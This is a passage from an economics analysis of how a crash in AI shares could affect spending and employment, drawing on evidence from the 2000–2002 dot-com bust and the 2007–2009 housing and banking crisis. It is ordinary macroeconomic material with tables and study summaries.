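The argument wrongly assumes that spending and asset prices react immediately to the central bank. In practice, rate cuts work slowly, and laid-off workers take time to find jobs in other industries. Nervous lenders may also pass on only part of the cut. If the policy rate falls by two percentage points but lenders add two points for risk, a developer pays the same interest rate as before. A crash could therefore cause a short recession even if the central bank responded well, so the word "only" is too strong. There is a convincing case for the weaker claim that the depth and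 length of the recession depend heavily on how far and how fast interest rates can fall.

An AI bust would ease some of the inflation that hindered rate cuts in late 2026, because data centers would need less electricity and fewer construction workers. It would have less effect on the war-related rise in energy prices, which the Bank of England names as one reason interest rates have gone up.

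## What happened to demand after the dot-com crash

American technology shares have collapsed once before after an investment boom. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq lost nearly 80 percent of its value and the S&P 500 lost about half. The 2001 recession barely reduced GDP, but business investment fell for two years, and the number of jobs did not return to its old peak until early 2005.

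### From the peak to the bottom

The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates when the crash began, taking its policy rate from 4.75 percent in June 1999 to 6.5 percent in May 2000. Oil prices roughly tripled between early 1999 and late 2000. The Nasdaq peaked on March 10, 2000, and had halved by the end of the year. The S&P 500 was still within 1 percent of its record at the start of September, so people who owned a broad mix of shares had lost little until the last months of the year.

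On January 3, 2001, the Federal Reserve made an unscheduled cut of half a percentage point to the federal funds rate. It cut ten more times that year, bringing the rate to 1.75 percent by December. The NBER dates the start of the recession to March 2001, when the longest expansion it had recorded until then ended. The attacks of September 11 closed the stock market for the rest of that week, and the Federal Reserve cut the rate by another half point before trading resumed. The recession ended in November.

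Share prices kept falling for almost another year. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and the telecom company WorldCom in July 2002, both after accounting frauds, and investors began to doubt other companies' profits. The S&P 500 lost another third of its value after the recession ended, almost half of its total loss, before reaching its low on October 9, 2002. Spending can take two years to respond to share prices, so the earlier losses were probably still reducing it in 2002 as well. Even so, GDP grew in every quarter of that year.

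*2001 recession employment issues* (2010), a post on an economics blog, names the oil price, the stock market crash and September 11 as the three causes of the recession. The attacks came six months into the recession, so they cannot have started it, but the NBER committee thought the decline might have been too mild to count as a recession without them. Growth resumed in the quarter after the attacks, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Macroeconomic Performance in 2002* (2003).

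### Which kinds of spending fell

The table combines national accounts from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (*Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*) with payroll figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column shows how many percentage points each component added to or subtracted from GDP growth in 2001. The accounts date from 2009, and later revisions have raised GDP growth slightly in each year.

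| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | Effect on 2001 growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% | |
| Household consumption | 4.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | +1.7 |
| Business equipment and software | 9.4% | −4.9% | −6.2% | 2.8% | −0.4 |
| Business structures | 6.8% | −2.3% | −17.1% | −4.1% | −0.1 |
| Housing investment | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 0.0 |
| Exports | 8.7% | −5.4% | −2.3% | 1.3% | −0.6 |
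| Imports | 13.1% | −2.7% | 3.4% | 4.1% | +0.4 |
| Government purchases | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 2.5% | +0.6 |
| Change in inventories | +$56.5 billion | −$31.7 billion | +$11.9 billion | +$14.3 billion | −0.9 |
| Payroll jobs (yearly average) | 131.8 million | 131.8 million | 130.3 million | 130.0 million | |

Inventory cuts were the largest drag on growth in 2001. Companies had added $56.5 billion of unsold goods to their inventories in 2000. When sales disappointed, they produced less than they sold and reduced their inventories by $31.7 billion. Such cuts are usually brief because companies eventually run out of excess goods to sell, and inventories were adding to growth again in 2002.

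Exports fell partly because the technology bust was worldwide, so foreign companies also cut their purchases of American computers and network equipment. The strong dollar also made American goods expensive abroad.

Spending on equipment and software fell for longer, and business construction fell further still in 2002, after the recession. Business investment fell in nine of the ten quarters beginning in late 2000, according to *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble* (2003), a study for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. The study compares the slump to the investment-led slumps of the late nineteenth century. Business investment typically rises by a little more than 8 percent in the first four quarters of a recovery. After the 2001 recession, it shrank by 2.2 percent a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Waiting for the Investment Boom?* (2003).

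Economists often describe 2001 as a recession in which businesses cut spending but consumers did not. Bauer, Haltom and Rubio-Ramírez (2005) attribute the fall in output almost entirely to business capital spending. Desai and Goolsbee (2004), in *Investment, Overhang, and Tax Policy*, note that falling equipment investment normally accounts for 10 to 20 percent of the decline in GDP during a recession, but accounted for 120 percent in 2001. The figure exceeds 100 percent because other spending rose, and it is so large partly because the decline in GDP was small. In 2003 the White House's economists put that decline at 0.6 percent over three quarters, about a quarter of the average for earlier recessions. Revisions have since made it smaller. The quarterly growth rates in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Real Gross Domestic Product* imply that output in the third quarter of 2001 was only about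 0.1 percent below its level at the end of 2000.

Consumers never cut their spending after the dot-com crash, but they increased it more slowly, and that slowed the economy as much as the bust in equipment and software investment. GDP growth fell by 2.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2001. Consumption accounted for 1.4 points of the drop, equipment and software for 1.3, exports for 1.5, and inventories for 0.8. Americans also bought less from abroad, which offset 2.2 points of the drop.

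### What the wealth effect predicted

At the peak in 2000, households' shares were worth roughly $13.4 trillion. If those shares moved in line with the S&P 500, households had lost about $6.5 trillion by October 2002. If each dollar lost eventually reduces annual spending by 3 cents, those losses should have lowered spending by $195 billion a year, or 2.7 percent of consumption in 2002. At 1 cent per dollar, the reduction is $65 billion, or 0.9 percent. Because the losses built up over two and a half years and people react slowly, even the higher estimate implies about one percentage point less consumption growth each year for two or three years. Consumption normally grows by 3 percent or more a year, so it should still have grown.

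Consumption did slow by about that much or more. It grew by 4.7 percent in 2000 and by 2.5 to 2.8 percent in each of the next three years. But starting from 2000 exaggerates the slowdown, because households were still spending some of their 1999 gains that year. Job losses would also have slowed consumption even if nobody had owned shares. The national figures are consistent with a wealth effect of 3 cents but are not enough to confirm it.

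Consumption rose from 68.6 percent of GDP in 2000 to 70.3 percent in 2003, while shareholders were losing trillions. Its share rose because business investment shrank and several other forces supported consumers, so the increase does not rule out that stock losses reduced spending. Furman's test of the AI boom compares stock wealth with consumption's share of GDP. Applied to these years, it would imply that Americans spent more because their stocks had fallen, which is implausible. That is a good reason not to rely on the test when stocks are rising either.

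### Why consumers kept spending

Personal income helped support demand after the crash. Piger (2002), in *Was the Recent Economic Downturn a Recession?*, found no sustained fall in income. Total employment had dropped by only 1.4 percent by the time he wrote, less than in any of the six previous recessions.

House prices rose by about a quarter between early 2000 and late 2002. American homes were worth roughly $12 trillion at the start, so their owners gained about $3 trillion, nearly half of what shareholders lost. The gains also went to different people from those who lost money on shares. A nurse who owned a house but no shares was better off, and was more likely to spend some of the gain than a rich shareholder was to cut back over a loss.

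Falling mortgage rates supported demand. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage fell from about 8.5 percent in May 2000 to 5.2 percent in June 2003, and millions of homeowners refinanced. On a $150,000 mortgage, going from 8.5 to 5.5 percent cuts the monthly payment from $1,153 to $852. The lender loses what the borrower saves, but total spending still rises because a family with a mortgage usually spends more of an extra $300 a month than the investors who own the loan would.

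Many homeowners who refinanced also borrowed more than they owed on the old loan and kept the difference. Federal Reserve economists Glenn Canner, Karen Dynan and Wayne Passmore estimated that people took out about $130 billion this way in 2001 and the first half of 2002. About a third of it went on home improvements, a quarter on repaying other debts and a sixth on ordinary consumer spending.

Cheap credit also raised car sales, which jumped in October 2001 after General Motors and then its rivals responded to September 11 by offering zero-interest loans. Household purchases of durable goods such as cars and furniture rose by 4.3 percent in 2001 and 7.1 percent in 2002. The Chicago Fed calls this highly unusual, because spending on durable goods and home building normally collapses in a recession and often starts falling several quarters before the rest of the economy. In 2001 these were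 the parts of demand that responded to the interest rate cuts, while business investment hardly responded.

### The tax rebates of 2001

President George W. Bush signed a large tax cut into law in June 2001. Its first installment was a rebate of up to $300 for a single person and $600 for a couple, about $38 billion in all. The Treasury could not print all the checks at once, so it mailed them over ten weeks from late July, in an order set by the second-to-last digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number. That digit is unrelated to income or habits, so similar families could receive the same check weeks apart by chance.

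David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles used this lottery in a study published in 2006. They arranged to add questions about the rebate to the government's survey of household spending, and compared families whose checks came early with families whose checks came later. Households spent 20 to 40 percent of the rebate on nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, in the three months when it arrived. After another three months, they had spent about two-thirds of it. Families with low incomes or little savings spent more of it than other families did.

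Two-thirds of the $38 billion in rebates is about $25 billion, or 0.7 percent of what American households spent in half a year. That is a substantial sum relative to a recession in which GDP fell by a few tenths of a percent, and it arrived at almost the ideal time. But the two-thirds estimate came from a sample that was small for this purpose, and its margin of error is wide. In a separate survey by Matthew Shapiro and Joel Slemrod, only 22 percent of people said they would mostly spend the rebate. Both results could be right, since a family that uses a check to pay off a credit card may build up the balance again by Christmas. Kanishka Misra and Paolo Surico later reanalyzed the data and found that almost half of families did not change their spending, while a minority, many of them with large mortgages, spent a lot. They concluded that the total effect was smaller than one would estimate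 from the average response.

The federal government also supported demand in less visible ways. Tax revenue from capital gains fell by more than half, from about $127 billion on gains made in 2000 to $49 billion on those made in 2002, so the Treasury automatically absorbed part of shareholders' losses. Federal purchases grew by 7.0 percent in 2002 and 6.8 percent in 2003, mostly for defense. But state and local purchases, which had been growing by more than 3 percent a year, almost stopped growing in 2003, when the earlier drop in tax revenue began to affect budgets.

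### Why business investment collapsed

Much of the boom in the late 1990s had a sound reason behind it, which was that computers were getting cheaper very fast. Doms (2004), in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, starts from the yearly cost of using a piece of equipment:

user cost = p(i + δ − π)

Here p is the purchase price, i the interest rate, δ the share of its value that equipment loses each year through aging, and π the yearly change in the price of new equipment. Suppose a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5 percent, the computer loses 10 percent of its value a year through aging, and prices fall 20 percent a year. Using it for a year costs 1,000 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20), or $350. A year later the same computer costs $800 new, and using it for a year costs $280. As the cost falls, companies find more jobs for which a computer is worth having.

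Doms compared actual investment in computers, software and communications equipment with the amount predicted by FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's statistical model of the American economy. From 1994 to 1998, the model predicted growth of 24.4 percent a year, close to the actual 25.2 percent. In 1999 it predicted 14.7 percent, but investment grew by 20.5 percent. In 2001 it predicted a rise of 7.9 percent, but investment fell by 7.8 percent. Ordinary economic causes can therefore explain most of the boom, but not its last two years or the bust.

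The internet startups were too small to explain the rest. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, put nearly $98 billion into startups outside health care in 2000, up from almost $18 billion in 1998. If the startups spent 5 percent of this on technology, their collapse accounts for only about 7.5 percent of the drop in technology spending between 2000 and 2002. A second estimate by Doms, based on employment in internet-related industries, gives 13 percent.

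Telephone and data companies mattered far more. Listed telecom companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. Doms estimates that they accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in the country's technology spending in 2001 and nearly all of the further fall in 2002. His estimate depends on the size of their 2001 cut, which he assumes was 20 percent. Company accounts show a cut of 25 percent, and a government survey shows only 7 percent.

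McCarthy (2004), in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, reports that telephone companies' yearly investment had long been between 15 and 20 percent of their existing capital, but reached almost 33 percent in 2000. In a standard model, investing that much makes sense only if the companies expected their profits to grow by about 9 to 10 percent a year after inflation, compared with 3.5 percent before. That was very optimistic for an old industry that already had a large network.

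Another possible cause of the drop, the year 2000 bug, probably explains little of it. The bug made companies replace old software and computers before the date changed, which fits the rush of orders in the late 1990s and the fall that followed. But Doms reports that such work cost only about $8 billion in 1998, its busiest year, when businesses spent some $305 billion on hardware and software.

He also doubts that most companies had wasted their money. Output per hour grew by more than 4 percent a year after the end of 2000, faster than during the boom, and it should have slowed if companies had bought useless machines. This evidence suggests that the severe overbuilding was confined to a few industries, and that telecom was large enough to pull down the national total.

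### Was there a capital overhang?

The popular explanation at the time was that a capital overhang, the excess equipment and buildings companies had acquired during the bubble, was holding investment down. Desai and Goolsbee reasoned that, if so, the industries that had increased investment most in the 1990s should have cut it most afterwards. National totals can't test this explanation, because a telecom company's spare switches don't reduce a railroad's need for locomotives.

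For each industry they estimated:

ln(I₂₀₀₂) − ln(I₂₀₀₀) = α + β × [ln(I₁₉₉₄→₁₉₉₉ growth)]

The left side is the change in the logarithm of equipment investment during the bust, and the term in square brackets is the same change between 1994 and 1999. The constant α captures changes common to all industries. If overhang was important, β should be clearly negative. The paper then repeats the test for types of equipment and buildings and for individual companies.

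| What they compared | Number | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 81 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| Manufacturing industries only | 23 | −0.53 | 0.19 |
| Types of equipment and buildings | 34 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Companies (change in investment relative to capital) | 3,249 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

Only manufacturing shows a clear link between investment growth in the boom and cuts in the bust, because an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. In manufacturing, an industry whose investment had grown 10 percent more than another's during the boom cut it by about 5 percent more in the bust. But manufacturing made up only 22 percent of equipment investment. The link was also at least as strong for growth in 1994–97 as for growth in 1997–99, when the bubble was at its height, which suggests that the cuts had more to do with the long decline of American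 factories than with the stock market.

Desai and Goolsbee also found that companies whose share prices had soared in the 1990s responded to Tobin's q after 2000 much as they always had. This is consistent with the crash having done harm, because a bubble can raise investment by raising q and then lower it again as q falls. But they rejected the idea that leftover equipment kept investment down after that.

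McCarthy's results seem to show the opposite. Across 54 industries, those with the highest investment rates in 1996–2000 reduced them most in 2001, and the pattern was not limited to telecom. The studies disagree partly because McCarthy measured how much industries were investing, while Desai and Goolsbee measured how fast their investment had grown. An industry that always replaces its equipment quickly has a high investment rate even if it never had a boom. McCarthy also acknowledges that the high-investment industries may have cut back more because they lowered their forecasts more than others did.

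The Desai and Goolsbee test has a serious weakness for telecom. Their boom ends in 1999, but the most extreme telecom spending came in 2000, when communications equipment supplied more than half of all growth in equipment investment. Their main industry test also counts every industry equally, so telecom would be only one or two of 81 data points even if it had an enormous overhang and caused two-thirds of the fall in technology spending.

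John Leahy raised a deeper objection when the paper was presented at the Brookings Institution. Suppose all companies were reasonably optimistic in 1999, then learned in 2000 that technology would earn them less than they had hoped. They would all have too much capital at once. The cut in investment would appear in α, the part common to everyone, so comparing industries would not reveal the overhang. William Nordhaus offered some evidence against an overhang concentrated in particular industries, since investment rates in the early 2000s differed no more between industries than in other business cycles. That evidence does not rule out an overhang spread across the whole economy.

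The evidence therefore supports a real surplus in telecom networks but little or no overhang in most other industries, where poor sales and uncertainty more likely explain the weak investment. The Economic Report of the President's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2004) lists overhang, corporate scandals and fears about world politics among the forces still holding the economy back in early 2003.

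Congress tried to revive investment with tax breaks. From 2002 companies could immediately deduct 30 percent of the cost of new equipment, rising to 50 percent from May 2003. The 2003 law also cut the tax on dividends. Desai and Goolsbee estimated that the deductions raised investment by only 1 to 2 percent and that the dividend cut did almost nothing. Kevin Hassett, who had studied the same measures, objected that the deductions were due to expire, which gave companies a strong reason to buy early.

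Later research has settled much of this. In 2017, Eric Zwick and James Mahon used the tax records of more than 120,000 companies and found that the deductions had raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10 percent between 2001 and 2004, relative to other equipment. Hassett was therefore closer to the truth about the deductions. Danny Yagan compared companies affected by the dividend tax cut with similar unaffected companies and found no difference in their investment, as Desai and Goolsbee had predicted.

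### The slow return of jobs

The 2001 recession lasted eight months by the NBER's dating, but employment did not reach its low until almost two years afterward. The number of jobs on company payrolls fell from about 132.5 million in early 2001 to just under 130 million in the summer of 2003, and did not pass its old peak until early 2005. Unemployment rose from 4.2 percent to 6.2 percent by August 2003, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Economy and Jobs Watch* (2003).

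Jobs were lost in 2002 both because demand was weak and because output per hour was rising rapidly. Lansing (2003), in *Growth in the Post-Bubble Economy*, calculated that GDP grew at an average rate of 2.7 percent in the five quarters after the recession. That is slow for a recovery. If each hour of work produces 4 percent more than a year before and output rises by only 2.7 percent, companies need about 1.3 percent fewer hours. The same GDP growth would have created jobs in the 1980s.

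American factories lost more than 2.5 million jobs between early 2001 and early 2004 and never got most of them back. Competition from China, which joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, was an important cause and would have eliminated factory jobs even without the crash in share prices. The dot-com bust was therefore not responsible for all the jobs missing in 2003.

### How far the share crash was to blame

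Weak aggregate demand caused the 2001 recession. Companies could have made more than people wanted to buy. Productivity surged, and inflation across everything the country produced slowed from 2.4 percent in 2001 to 1.7 percent in 2002. If the economy had lost its ability to produce, productivity would have suffered and prices would have risen faster.

It is harder to say how much of the missing demand was due to falling share prices. They probably explain a good part of the slowdown in consumption, perhaps a percentage point of growth a year. They also cut off funding for startups and young telecom companies that had been paying for equipment by selling shares. At the Brookings meeting, Benjamin Friedman observed that the bubble was the first time since World War II that American companies had raised significantly more money by selling shares than they spent buying them back.

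The case is weaker for established companies. In an earlier study, *Equipment expenditures since 1995* (2001), McCarthy concluded that capital spending in the late 1990s would have been much the same if share prices had stayed near their historical averages. Telephone companies had also laid far more cable than their customers needed. Investors and the companies recognized this at about the same time, but the companies would have had to stop building whatever happened to their shares.

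In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (2003), James Stock and Mark Watson found that share prices were among the few indicators that pointed to slower growth, though none of these indicators predicted how abrupt the slowdown would be. Housing starts, equipment orders and consumer confidence, which had been reliable before, did not signal the slowdown. According to Kliesen's *The 2001 recession* (2003), the fall in investment was the main surprise for professional forecasters.

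Without the policy response, the recession would probably have been longer and clearly visible in GDP. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points in 2001. If each point raises output by 0.75 percent after a year or two, as in the earlier example of a central bank facing a crash, the cuts added about 3.6 percent to output. Output grew by 4.1 percent between 2001 and 2003, so without the cuts it would hardly have grown. It would surely have fallen in some quarters, and unemployment would have risen well above 6.2 percent.

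This comparison assumes tighter policy than was realistic, because no central bank would have kept its rate at 6.5 percent while jobs disappeared and inflation slowed. A central bank that followed Taylor's rule would have cut to around 3 percent, and on the same assumption output would have ended up about 1 percent lower than it did. The actual cuts came too late to prevent the recession, because they began only two months before it started and most of their effect arrived in 2002 and 2003.

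The Federal Reserve had room to cut interest rates because they started at 6.5 percent and inflation was under control, and the government had room to borrow because it was running a surplus of more than $200 billion. Banks were healthy enough to pass the lower rates on to home buyers, and household mortgage debt rose from about $4.8 trillion at the end of 2000 to almost $7 trillion three years later. John Taylor later argued that the Federal Reserve had helped to inflate the housing bubble that followed by keeping rates so far below the level implied by his rule for setting them. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve when the bubble burst, disagreed and put more of the blame on lax mortgage lending.

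## Why the 2008 crash cut demand so much more

The recession of December 2007 to June 2009 started with falling house prices, not a technology bust, and turned into a banking crisis. Relative to the size of the economy, American households probably lost less on shares than in the dot-com crash, yet spending fell much further. Comparing the two crashes helps show what turns lost wealth into a deep recession.

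House prices peaked in 2006 and fell by about 30 percent over the next three years. Losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records, spread to the banks and funds that had invested in them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. The S&P 500 fell from its peak in October 2007 to its low in March 2009.

For the 2008 crash, the table uses the $5.6 trillion housing loss from *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) and the $6 trillion share loss that Baker reported during the crash. The percentages are shares of GDP in 2000 and 2007.

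| | Dot-com crash, 2000–2002 | Housing and banking crisis, 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Households' loss on shares | $6.5 trillion (63% of GDP) | about $6 trillion (41% of GDP) |
| Change in the value of homes | gain of about $3 trillion (29%) | loss of $5.6 trillion (39%) |
| Combined loss | $3.5 trillion (34%) | $11.6 trillion (80%) |
| Real household consumption | kept growing, but more slowly | fell by about 3% |
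| Real GDP | fell by less than 0.5% | fell by about 4% |
| Peak unemployment | 6.3% (June 2003) | 10.0% (October 2009) |
| Length of recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Jobs back at their old peak | early 2005 | 2014 |

At the market's low in March 2009, the loss on shares briefly exceeded $6 trillion, but even then it was no bigger relative to GDP than the dot-com loss. Demand fell much more after 2007 because home values fell too. At 3 cents per dollar, losses on shares would have cut yearly spending by about $195 billion after the dot-com crash and $180 billion after 2007. At 6 cents per dollar of housing wealth, rising home values would have added $180 billion to spending after the dot-com crash, almost offsetting the losses on shares. Falling home values would have cut spending by another $336 billion after 2007, for a total cut of $516 billion, or 3.6 percent of GDP. Baker's estimate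 at the time was more than $500 billion. The dot-com calculation is less certain, because the 6 cents comes from a period of falling prices and people may respond less to gains.

The housing bust also removed demand directly. Home building fell from about 6.7 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 2.7 percent in mid-2009, and most of that money had gone to American workers and suppliers. If all the data center spending above its earlier trend stopped, the direct loss of American output would be at most a sixth of the loss from home building.

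### Spending where house prices fell most

Atif Mian, Kamalesh Rao and Amir Sufi compared places where house prices collapsed with places where they barely moved. They measured each county's spending from a sample of MasterCard transactions, scaled up to match official retail sales. They measured car purchases from new vehicle registrations, recorded by the buyer's home zip code. They estimated each area's wealth from tax returns, census data and a local house price index, and took its debts from credit records.

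For each area they calculated how much of people's net worth the fall in house prices had destroyed:

housing net worth shock = (% change in house prices × value of homes in 2006) / net worth in 2006

A family with a $300,000 house, a $240,000 mortgage and $40,000 of savings has a net worth of $100,000. If house prices fall 20 percent, it loses $60,000, or 60 percent of its net worth. A family with the same house and savings but no mortgage also loses $60,000, but that is only 18 percent of its $340,000 net worth. The fall in house prices destroyed about 45 percent of households' net worth in the worst-hit tenth of zip codes and almost none in the least affected tenth.

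Counties where homes lost more value cut spending more, by 5.4 cents for each additional dollar lost. The cuts were largest for cars and smallest for groceries.

A local factory closure could produce the same pattern by lowering both house prices and spending. To account for this, Mian and colleagues used an index of how easily builders can add homes in each city. Prices rose more in the boom and fell more in the bust in cities where hills and water left little room to build. Those cities did not have unusual wage growth or unusually many construction workers before the crash, so terrain is a reasonable way to isolate housing losses that local industry did not cause. Mian and colleagues estimated an MPC of 7.2 cents using only the part of the price fall that terrain predicts.

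At 6 cents of lost spending per dollar of lost home value, the $5.6 trillion loss on homes explains $336 billion of lost spending. Consumer spending in 2009 was about $870 billion below its earlier trend, so falling home values account for almost 40 percent of the gap. This calculation assumes that the link between home values and spending across counties also holds for the country as a whole, and it leaves out anything that raised or lowered spending everywhere at once, such as interest rate cuts.

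The study has no useful estimate for shares. Making one required assuming that all households own the same mix of shares, which leaves little difference between counties to compare. The estimate has the wrong sign, but it is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

### Did debt make people cut back more?

For the same dollar loss, households with large mortgages relative to their home values reduced their car purchases much more than households with small ones. For each dollar their homes lost, people spent about 3 cents less on new cars where mortgages were 90 percent or more of home values, compared with 1 cent less where mortgages were under 30 percent. The response was also almost three times as strong in zip codes with average incomes under $35,000 as in those above $200,000. Across zip codes, mortgage debt relative to home values had almost no correlation with income or net worth,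 so being poorer doesn't by itself explain why indebted households cut spending more.

One likely reason is that falling home prices made it harder to borrow. When a home loses value, its owner has less to borrow against, and a lender may refuse to replace an old mortgage with a cheaper one. Mian and colleagues estimate that each dollar of lost home value reduced refinancing by 8 cents in zip codes with little mortgage debt and by 17 cents in those with a lot. Mortgage rates were falling fast, but the people who most needed lower payments often couldn't get them. Refinancing had supported spending after the dot-com crash, but it helped much less in places where homes were worth less than their mortgages.

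Kaplan, Mitman and Violante (2020), in *The Housing Boom and Bust*, accept that falling house prices reduced spending but doubt that debt contributed much. They built a model economy in which households of different ages earn, rent, buy homes and take out mortgages, and simulated the boom and bust using changes in income, credit conditions and beliefs about future demand for housing. They then ran the simulation with each cause alone. Changes in beliefs produced nearly all of the rise and fall in house prices. The fall in house prices explained about half of the drop in spending on nondurable goods and services, and lower earnings explained the rest. Changes in credit conditions had almost no effect on house prices or spending.

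Part of the explanation is the American mortgage, which usually runs for 30 years at a fixed rate. The lender can't demand extra money when the house loses value, so a family that keeps up its payments can spend as before if it wants to. In a question-and-answer version of the study, Kaplan, Mitman and Violante (2019) attribute the fall in spending to a wealth effect, meaning that owners cut back because they were poorer. They had also repeated the regional comparison with other data and found much the same total effect of house prices as Mian and colleagues. But according to Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?*, they found little separate effect of debt once they allowed for the fall in prices.

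The two sides probably disagree partly because they looked at different purchases. Mian and colleagues had zip-code data only for car sales, so all their evidence that spending fell more among indebted households concerns cars. Kaplan and colleagues studied nondurables. Most people borrow to buy a car but hardly anyone borrows to buy groceries, so debt could have mattered a great deal for car sales and little for grocery sales. Debt would still be important in that case, because cars accounted for $380 billion of the $870 billion gap in spending.

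Beliefs and credit are also hard to separate. *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom* (Jacobson, 2025) shows how easier credit can make buyers more optimistic. Easier credit raises prices, people gradually revise their price forecasts upwards, and prices rise again. If this happened, a model that treats beliefs as a separate cause understates the role of credit.

### Jobs that depend on local customers

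*What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?* (Mian and Sufi, 2014) found that restaurants and shops cut more jobs where house prices fell most, but factories there did no worse than factories elsewhere. Similarly, the county study of stock wealth found that share gains mainly affected jobs that depend on local customers. Mian and Sufi also checked whether dependence on construction, uncertainty about government policy or tighter credit explained the local job losses, and found that none of them did.

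Mian and Sufi also looked for signs that the hardest-hit counties were adjusting. In theory, some laid-off waiters accept lower wages and are hired by employers who sell to the rest of the country, while other laid-off workers move away. Mian and Sufi found little sign that wages had adjusted or that people had left, and no significant growth in industries that sell outside the county. The lost demand therefore caused unemployment, at least for the two years they studied.

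In a 2012 draft, they estimated that household losses had eliminated almost 4 million jobs, about 65 percent of all the jobs lost. That estimate is less certain than the comparison behind it, because they assumed that factory workers everywhere lost their jobs for the same reason as the waiters, which was that households across the country were buying less. Some factories may instead have lost orders or cut staff because firms couldn't borrow.

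### The banking panic

Before 2008, many lenders funded themselves with money they had to repay within days. Much of it came from repos, short-term loans for which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. An investment bank might buy $100 billion of securities with $3 billion of its owners' money and $97 billion from repos and similar loans. If its lenders refuse to renew $20 billion of those loans, it has to sell securities quickly. At a 15 percent discount, it must sell $23.5 billion worth to raise the cash, and the $3.5 billion loss is more than the owners' $3 billion. Other banks that own the same securities then have losses too, and their lenders start to worry.

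Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, argues that the panic among investors was the main reason the recession was so severe. Investors couldn't tell which securities contained bad mortgages, so they stopped buying almost anything backed by private loans, including credit card debt and student loans. That made borrowing more expensive or impossible for people and firms with no connection to subprime mortgages.

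Bernanke compared the panic with the housing bust by using factor analysis, a statistical method, to summarize a large set of daily financial data in four uncorrelated series. Two tracked the panic through the run on short-term funding and the sell-off in non-mortgage credit. The other two tracked investors' loss of confidence in mortgages and the weakening of the banks. He then tested how well each series predicted monthly output, jobs and spending between 2006 and 2012. The two panic series predicted the steep decline, but the housing and bank solvency series did not, even together.

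Forecasting errors at the time also suggest that the breakdown in lending deepened the recession. In October 2008, Federal Reserve staff expected unemployment to peak a little above 7 percent, as Bernanke recalls in Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis*. It reached 10 percent. The staff already knew how far house prices had fallen, but their main economic model could not adequately represent a breakdown in lending.

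Direct evidence from companies also links the loss of credit to job losses. *How does household credit affect employment?* (Mondragon, 2015) lists the loss of credit to firms as one of the main competing explanations of the recession, citing a 2014 study by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich. Chodorow-Reich compared firms that had borrowed from healthy banks before the crisis with firms whose banks got into trouble. He estimated that the loss of credit caused between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium-sized firms in his sample in the year after Lehman failed. Large firms, which have other ways to raise money, showed no clear effect.

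Bernanke's test is biased toward the panic explanation for two reasons. Investors try to anticipate recessions, so some of the fear in late 2008 may have been fear of a recession that was already coming. The test also picks up sudden changes, while households pay down debt over years, a problem Bernanke acknowledges. He had a personal interest in the answer too, since he ran the Federal Reserve during the crisis and the result supports the unpopular bank rescues. Paul Krugman disagreed with his conclusion. He thought the housing bust mattered more, because declines in home building and consumer spending made up so much of the slump and the economy stayed weak long after the panic had ended. Bruegel's *Financial panic and the Great Recession* (2018) describes their exchange.

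Comparing counties has the opposite bias. It misses most of the panic's effect, because the panic raised borrowing costs in every county at once. Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, who had worked with Bernanke on the financial accelerator, used both regional and national data in 2018. They found that household finances help to explain why some regions lost more jobs than others, while the disruption of banking was central to job losses nationally. The best reading of the evidence is probably that the housing losses were large enough to cause a recession on their own, and that the panic made it the worst since the 1930s.

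Other factors also prolonged the slump. The Federal Reserve had cut its policy rate almost to zero by December 2008 and could not cut it further. In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, Josh Bivens blames the weak economy of the 2010s mainly on governments that cut spending too soon.

### What this means for a crash in AI shares

If household debt made 2008 so bad, a crash in AI shares should do less damage per dollar lost. Rich households own most of the shares, and few of them would have trouble getting a car loan after share prices fell. On the earlier estimates, a $9 trillion loss on shares would reduce yearly spending by $90 billion to $270 billion. The same loss on homes, at 6 cents per dollar, would reduce it by $540 billion. People who have borrowed against their shares are an exception, because a broker, unlike a mortgage lender, can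 demand cash as soon as prices fall.

The panic explanation makes shareholders' own finances less important. A run starts when investors who expected to get their money back in full, at short notice, begin to doubt that they will. Shareholders are never promised their money back, which is one reason the dot-com crash didn't bring down the banks. Much of the debt behind data centers is also long-term, and the private credit funds that hold part of it can often limit withdrawals. The weak points would be hedge funds that rely on short-term loans and banks that lend to private credit funds. If losses at these firms made lenders refuse other borrowers too, people who own no shares could lose access to credit, and the fall in spending would no longer depend on the MPC of the rich.

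In Kaplan and colleagues' model, people cut spending because they are poorer, whether or not they have debts. A change in beliefs about AI profits could also lower share prices and data center orders together, even if banks didn't become more cautious. But the model can't show how much rich shareholders would cut back. It was built to study housing, and the richest 1 percent own only 7 percent of the wealth in it, compared with 46 percent in the survey data they used. A fall in house prices also hurts far more people than a fall in share prices. In the model, it leaves households that account for about 80 percent of consumption worse off.

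### Bivens's comparison with 2006–2009

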